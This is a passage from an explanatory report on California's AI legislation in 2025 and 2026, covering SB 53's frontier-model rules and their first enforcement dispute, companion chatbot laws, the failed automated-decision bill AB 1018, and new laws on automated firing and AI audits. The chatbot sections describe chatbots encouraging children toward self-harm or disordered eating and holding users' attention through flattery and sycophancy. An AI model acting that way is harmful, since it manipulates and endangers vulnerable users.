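The act's penalty clause names only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations |
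| Safety standard | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms | The developer's own published framework |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
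| Changes to thresholds | By state regulation | By the Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

### Enforcement since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the law, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two disagreed over whether the model could act autonomously enough to need those safeguards. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office told the magazine that it was committed to enforcing state law, which left open whether it would act in this case.

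The dispute shows how much the law depends on the wording of each company's framework, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise. The committee's audit amendment would have required auditors to report any passage too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. Even if that amendment had survived, the first audit would have been four years away.

The attorney general also has to judge these technical questions without the help of SB 69, another 2025 bill, which would have built up AI expertise in the state's Department of Justice but died in Assembly Appropriations. The public will have little official information on how SB 53 is working until 2027, when the first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due.

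### Two bills on companion chatbots

The committee also passed two bills on companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a human-like social relationship with users. On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed SB 243, by the San Diego Democrat Steve Padilla, and vetoed Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064, while TechNet and other industry groups opposed it.

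SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, warn that it may not suit minors, and have a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. It must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit content for that user.

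Under AB 1064, a company could not offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering mental health therapy without supervision, and engaging in sexually explicit conversation. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary also lists "excessive sycophancy", meaning too much flattery and agreement.

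If a chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to starve herself, the company violates SB 243 only if it failed to take the required precautions, and the law has no specific rule about eating disorders. Under AB 1064, the company would have broken the law by offering her the chatbot at all if it could have foreseen that the chatbot might do this.

Newsom objected to the breadth of AB 1064, writing that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products it covered. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent", but argued that adolescents had to learn to use AI safely and could not if the law kept it from them. Private lawsuits do not explain why he treated the two companion chatbot bills differently, since both let people sue.

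The text partly supports the first part of his argument. A company can make a chatbot's harmful answers rarer but can seldom rule them out, and its own tests will usually show that safeguards sometimes fail. If "foreseeably capable" covered every failure a company could expect, probably no current chatbot would have passed. In the September analysis of SB 53, the committee's staff described chatbots as designed to hold users' attention through flattery and sycophancy, which suggests many products already had one of the listed faults. A court might have read "foreseeably capable" to cover only failures likely in ordinary use, but a company facing lawsuits would have had reason to prepare for the broader reading.

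The second part is less convincing. AB 1064 applied to companion chatbots, so schools could still have taught children with other AI tools. An obvious reply to Newsom is that a company that expects its product to encourage children to harm themselves should keep it away from them until it has fixed the problem. That answers his point about access but leaves open how safe the product must be. A standard based on reasonable design and testing would have been easier to apply, but it would have let some dangerous products through.

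SB 243's protections for minors depend on the company knowing a user's age. Another 2025 law, AB 1043, should narrow this gap starting in 2027 by making devices and app stores pass a user's age range to app developers.

SB 243 took effect in January 2026, except for the requirement that companies report to the state on their suicide-prevention protocols, which starts on July 1, 2027. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the later date as the law's effective date (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025). A guide by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov (2026) lists the law as already in force in July 2026 and puts the damages at $1,000 per violation. Newsom promised to work on a further bill in 2026. Chatbot proposals that year included SB 1119 and ballot initiatives.

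### The other AI bills of 2025

The table covers the year's other main AI bills except two on automated decisions. Lawmakers postponed AB 1018 to 2026, and Newsom vetoed SB 7.

| Bill and author | What it does, or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AB 853 (Wicks) | Makes large platforms show provenance data, which records where a file came from and whether AI made it, and makes camera makers offer to embed it | Signed; applies to platforms from January 2027 and cameras from January 2028 |
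| AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan) | Strengthens legal remedies against "nudification" apps and services that knowingly or recklessly help them | Signed; in force since January 2026 |
| AB 1043 (Wicks) | Makes devices and app stores ask for users' ages and share an age range with apps, without requiring identity documents | Signed; applies from January 2027 |
| AB 316 (Krell) | Stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously | Signed; in force since January 2026 |
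| AB 489 (Mia Bonta) | Bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | Signed; in force since January 2026 |
| AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan) | Would let copyright owners find out whether a developer trained a generative AI model on their registered works | Carried into 2026 in the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| AB 222 (Bauer-Kahan) | Would have made data centers report their energy efficiency and had regulators study their effect on other customers' bills | Died in Senate Appropriations |

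AB 316 removes only one defense, and a plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

Of the six AI bills Bauer-Kahan wrote, only AB 621 became law in 2025. Besides the bills already mentioned, Senate Appropriations stopped AB 1405, which would have created a state register of AI auditors. As chair, she had influence over other members' bills, but she could not protect her own from defeat in the Senate or a veto.

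### Federal preemption

While the committee worked on these bills, Congress considered blocking state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision on July 1, two weeks before the committee's first hearing on SB 53.

California's legislators acted without waiting for a national law. In September, Wiener told the committee that a single federal rule would be ideal, but that Congress had "never passed even a basic data privacy law". Anthropic made a similar argument in its letter of support.

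Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow that standard instead, but breaking it also violates the California law. This option does not cover safety frameworks or transparency reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and if a court strikes down one part of the act, the rest remains in force.

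President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. Trump also asked for a proposal for a national law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety. Such a law would threaten SB 53 more than SB 243.

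An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To displace California's laws, the federal government needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a victory in court. Tokmakov's July 2026 guide still listed SB 53 and SB 243 among the laws AI companies had to follow. Unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them, the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and people harmed by violations of SB 243 can sue.

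## 2026: vetoed and delayed bills return

Several AI proposals that Newsom vetoed or lawmakers postponed in 2025 returned in 2026, the second year of the session. By October, California had new laws on automated firing, children's use of chatbots and AI auditors. It still had no general law on automated decisions, because the Senate never held a final vote on AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's third attempt at one.

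### AB 1018 in the Assembly

AB 1018 covered systems that "make or facilitate" consequential decisions about people, a broader test than AB 2930's "substantial factor". The list of decisions ran to 14 categories, among them jobs, rent, loans, bail, insurance and internet access. Staff set out the main requirements in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018* (2025):

- Developers would evaluate each system at least once a year for accuracy and for unequal effects on groups that civil rights law protects. An independent auditor would check that they had done this properly.
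- Deployers would notify people in writing before a decision and let them opt out of the automated system.
- After the decision, deployers would send a second notice within five days. People would then have 30 days to correct wrong information or appeal.
- Deployers whose system affected 6,000 or more people in three years would hire an independent auditor to examine its actual results, with the first audits due by 2030.
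- The attorney general, local prosecutors and two state labor and civil rights agencies could seek up to $25,000 per violation.

Bauer-Kahan's earlier bills had not required audits. Staff described the audits as "substantial but controversial".

Staff argued that discrimination was only part of the problem, because many of these systems predict badly for everyone. COMPAS, the program California uses to score prisoners, used 137 pieces of data per person and did no better than a formula using age and number of prior offenses. A journalist testing a hiring tool got high scores while reading an irrelevant Wikipedia entry aloud in German. Yearly accuracy tests might have exposed these flaws even in products that were equally bad for every group.

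The committee passed the bill 9 to 3 on April 22, 2025. Judiciary amended it, and Appropriations released it from the suspense file. On June 2 the full Assembly passed it 50 to 16, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*. The bill still included its provisions on evaluations, audits, notices, the opt-out and appeals.

### The fight in the Senate

CalChamber again led the business opposition. Its coalition wanted to exempt companies with 100 employees or fewer, delete the notice, opt-out and appeal rights, and let companies assess themselves. It argued that an audit requirement would let the few existing auditors charge inflated fees.

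Committee staff replied that a start-up with a handful of employees could build a widely used system, which was why the bill tied deployers' audits to the number of people affected. Staff also saw no reason notices would be unworkable everywhere. They conceded that appeals were harder, since an employer can't easily reverse a rejection after giving the job to someone else.

By September the bill had more than 70 opponents, according to LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. Hospitals and the health software company Epic said it would raise costs and harm patient care. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state courts, estimated the cost at up to $300 million a year. It warned that courts might lose the tools they use to assess defendants before trial, because the tools' developers had little reason to comply.

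The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) collected other estimates. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterwards. The State Water Board feared that the definition of an automated decision system would cover Excel workbooks. The bill's 2026 text explicitly excluded spreadsheets.

Bauer-Kahan was surprised by these figures, since state agencies had just reported having no high-risk systems at all. There is reason to doubt both sets of numbers, because the corrections department told the Senate's analysts that it used no platforms it considered automated decision systems, then listed COMPAS among the tools the bill might cover. However, the state's inventory isn't enough to judge the cost estimates, since much of the estimated cost would have fallen on counties and courts, which the inventory does not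 cover.

TechEquity, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill with the Service Employees International Union's California branch, thought the opposition was about more than cost. Its chief program officer, Samantha Gordon, told LAist that the two sides disagreed over whether these tools should face "basic scrutiny" at all. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at UC Berkeley who has audited algorithms for discrimination, said people could not contest a decision unless they knew a system was involved. But she questioned whether state agencies had the resources to enforce the bill.

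The Senate had already narrowed AB 1018 by removing the right to opt out, and amendments on September 5 exempted most generative AI and delayed developers' audits until 2030. Bauer-Kahan still held the bill back in the last hours of the 2025 session to allow more talks with Newsom and the bill's opponents. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) includes a statement in which she called this a pause and "not a retreat".

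### A rejected renter under two versions

AB 1018 returned to the Senate floor on August 21, 2026, with large amendments, and the Senate amended it again a week later. To see how much the bill had changed, suppose a woman applies for an apartment, and a tenant-screening program gives her a low score because it has confused her with someone who was once evicted. The landlord, a company with 40 employees, rejects her. The last column of the table is based on the text in CalMatters' *AB 1018*.

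| | Version the Assembly passed in June 2025 | Version of August 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The landlord notifies her in writing and lets her opt out of the score | The landlord gives notice, which can be a general one on its website. She cannot opt out |
| After the rejection | A second notice within 5 days | A written notice within 30 days, and details of the data and the score if she asks |
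| Correction and appeal | Within 30 days | Within 30 business days, but only because she was rejected and the landlord has more than 25 employees |
| Testing the program | Yearly evaluations by its developer, checked by an auditor, and an audit of actual results if the landlord's use affects 6,000 people in three years | None required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, local prosecutors and state agencies | Attorney general only, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem |

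The August version tied most of her rights to an "adverse outcome". A rejection clearly counts. If the landlord had accepted her but demanded a larger deposit, that would count only if it was likely to seriously limit or delay her access to the apartment, compared with what similar applicants were offered. If she had gotten the apartment on normal terms, she could not have used the bill to correct the eviction record, which might still hurt her the next time she moved.

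Under either version, someone else would probably be living in the apartment by the time she got the information corrected. The August text required the landlord to reverse the decision after a correction only "if feasible". If it wasn't, the landlord had to explain why and let her ask it to delete her data.

The loss of testing mattered more than the slower deadlines. A renter can recognize that an eviction on her record belongs to someone else, but she cannot tell from her own file whether the program gives Black applicants low scores more often than white ones. Detecting that pattern takes data on many applicants, and the August version did not require anyone to examine such data. The discrimination would still have been illegal under existing civil rights law, but it would have been found largely by chance.

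In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the Orange County business group OCBC called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but still objected to another layer of compliance rules, the risk of penalties, and possible conflicts with federal law and other states' laws. The objection about duplication was weaker than the year before, because the audits were gone and companies that already had to send people a similar notice under another law could use that notice.

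On August 30 the Senate moved AB 1018 to third reading, the last stage before a floor vote. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for August 31 and September 1, which lists what happened to Assembly bills in both houses, does not include it. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, which died when the two-year session ended.

The official record does not include a reason. Time was short, because California requires a bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before a vote, and the amendments of August 28 left only August 31, the last day of the session. But the Senate passed many other Assembly bills that day, including one by Bauer-Kahan on 3D-printed guns, so the shortage of time was probably not the only reason.

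### The privacy agency's rules

Californians have some general protection from automated decisions under rules written by the CPPA. The CCPA requires the agency to regulate people's rights to opt out of automated decision-making and to get information about it. Early in 2025, a group of legislators that included committee member Jacqui Irwin objected that the draft rules exceeded the agency's authority and that AI policy belonged to the Legislature. The agency narrowed its drafts and finished the rules that September. Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions starting in January 2027.

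The rules cover fewer decisions than AB 1018 would have. They apply only to businesses large enough to fall under the CCPA, and only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. If the landlord in the example met the CCPA's size test and rejected everyone below a certain score, the renter would be entitled to notice, an explanation, and either an opt-out or an appeal to a person. If a manager looked at the score, understood its limits and made their own decision, the rules would not apply. AB 1018 would have covered both cases because the score would at least have "facilitated" the decision.

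Legislators had objected to the agency, saying that these choices were theirs to make. But by the end of 2026, they had twice declined to bring AB 1018 to a final vote.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

In 2025, lawmakers passed SB 7, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would have required employers to notify workers 30 days before using automated decision systems at work. Shortly before it passed, McNerney removed workers' right to appeal and a ban on predicting their emotional state or political beliefs. Newsom vetoed it anyway, objecting that its notice rules covered even harmless tools.

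McNerney's next bill, SB 947, focused on firing and discipline, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state has this ban. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker and, on request, supply the data behind the decision. The law also forbids using a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights, such as joining a union, and punishing them for it.

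If warehouse software flags a slow worker for dismissal, for example, a manager now has to find support for that judgment before acting on it. The protection this gives depends on what counts as corroboration. A manager might discover that a broken scanner was to blame by reading the worker's file and talking to the supervisor, but not by only rereading the software's figures. CalChamber complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The complaint about standards has some merit, because the difference between "solely" and "primarily" will often be hard to prove.

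Part of what McNerney had cut from SB 7 became law in a separate bill, AB 1883. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, except for safety. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) counts AB 1883 and SB 947 among the year's wins for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

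Pressure from unions helps explain why these bills did better than AB 1018. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that labor leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven of them. One supporter, Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that because her voice is hoarse, she had struggled with software that scored her empathy. The two bills Newsom vetoed would have protected health care workers.

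### Children and chatbots

Newsom's veto of AB 1064 led Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, to propose a ballot initiative on children's chatbots. OpenAI filed a rival initiative, and the two agreed on a joint measure in January 2026. The Legislature acted before the November election, passing SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10.

SB 1119 amends SB 243, the companion chatbot law of 2025. Companies must assess and document the risks their chatbots pose to children, reduce those risks, and submit to independent compliance audits. They must also verify users' ages and limit by default how long a child can chat. Tobey and colleagues describe it as the only American law on companion chatbots that requires both a comprehensive risk assessment and independent child safety audits.

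AB 1064's test was whether harm was foreseeable, however careful the company had been. SB 1119 lets a company offer its chatbot to minors but regulates how it finds and reduces the dangers. If the chatbot encourages a child to starve herself, the main issue under SB 1119 is whether the company did the required work to prevent it.

This largely answers Newsom's objection that AB 1064 might amount to a ban. It also means a company can comply and still have a product that sometimes harms children. Much therefore depends on the audits. Lawmakers had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 the year before.

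A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, and so can a parent on the child's behalf. WilmerHale found no other bill in its review of the session that created this right; the rest left enforcement to the state. Age verification also closes the gap that SB 243 left when a company did not know a user's age, but adults may have to prove their age too.

Newsom signed two other child safety bills the same day. AB 226 repealed the Age-Appropriate Design Code, which courts had largely blocked since 2023, and replaced it with similar but stricter rules on children's data. The new law may well face the same First Amendment challenge. AB 1709 restricts addictive features on large platforms for users under 16 and creates a commission on online safety.

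On June 23, 2026, the committee also heard HR 117, a resolution by Bauer-Kahan and the Republican Diane Dixon. It urged Congress to end Section 230, the federal liability shield for online platforms, after two years unless Congress agreed on reforms. The resolution could not itself change federal law. Chris Ward, who presided while Bauer-Kahan presented it, said the committee had to narrow some of its own bills because of Section 230, according to the transcript in CalMatters. Ward's comment helps explain why the committee's bills often regulate a product's design rather than the content people post. Carl DeMaio, a Republican, would not support a resolution that left open what should replace Section 230.

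### A voluntary system of AI audits

SB 1119 requires audits for one kind of product. For AI in general, the Legislature created a voluntary system through two bills that Newsom signed in September.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which Senate Appropriations had stopped in 2025, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. McNerney's SB 813 tells the Government Operations Agency to qualify and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess the risks of large AI models. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan and McNerney presented the bills as a pair that would set standards for outside assessments. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the result as the infrastructure for voluntary review. AI companies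 do not have to hire the state-regulated reviewers.

During the fight over AB 1018, CalChamber's coalition objected to the cost of auditors and to their access to companies' secrets under "no standards of care or liability". State standards could answer part of that complaint, but they do little about the opposite worry, that the companies with the most to hide will avoid review. A developer that has cut corners can decline an outside assessment, even if developers confident in their models have reason to seek one, for example to reassure customers.

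The two laws may still make mandatory audits easier to pass later. One objection to the audit rule in SB 53 had been a shortage of auditors. With a registry and qualified reviewers in place, lawmakers would have a better idea of how many auditors there are and what their work costs.

### The position in December 2026

The Legislature's new two-year session opens on December 7, 2026. The Speaker appoints the committee's chair, a post Bauer-Kahan held throughout the session that just ended. Any new version of AB 1018 would have to start over as a new bill and would go to a different governor, since Newsom leaves office in January.

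Frontier models will be on the agenda again. On December 4, Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the 2024 law on labeling AI content, announced a bill on the "pacing" of AI. According to his office's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, the bill is meant to keep safety measures in step with the technology through more transparency, accountability and safeguards against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities".
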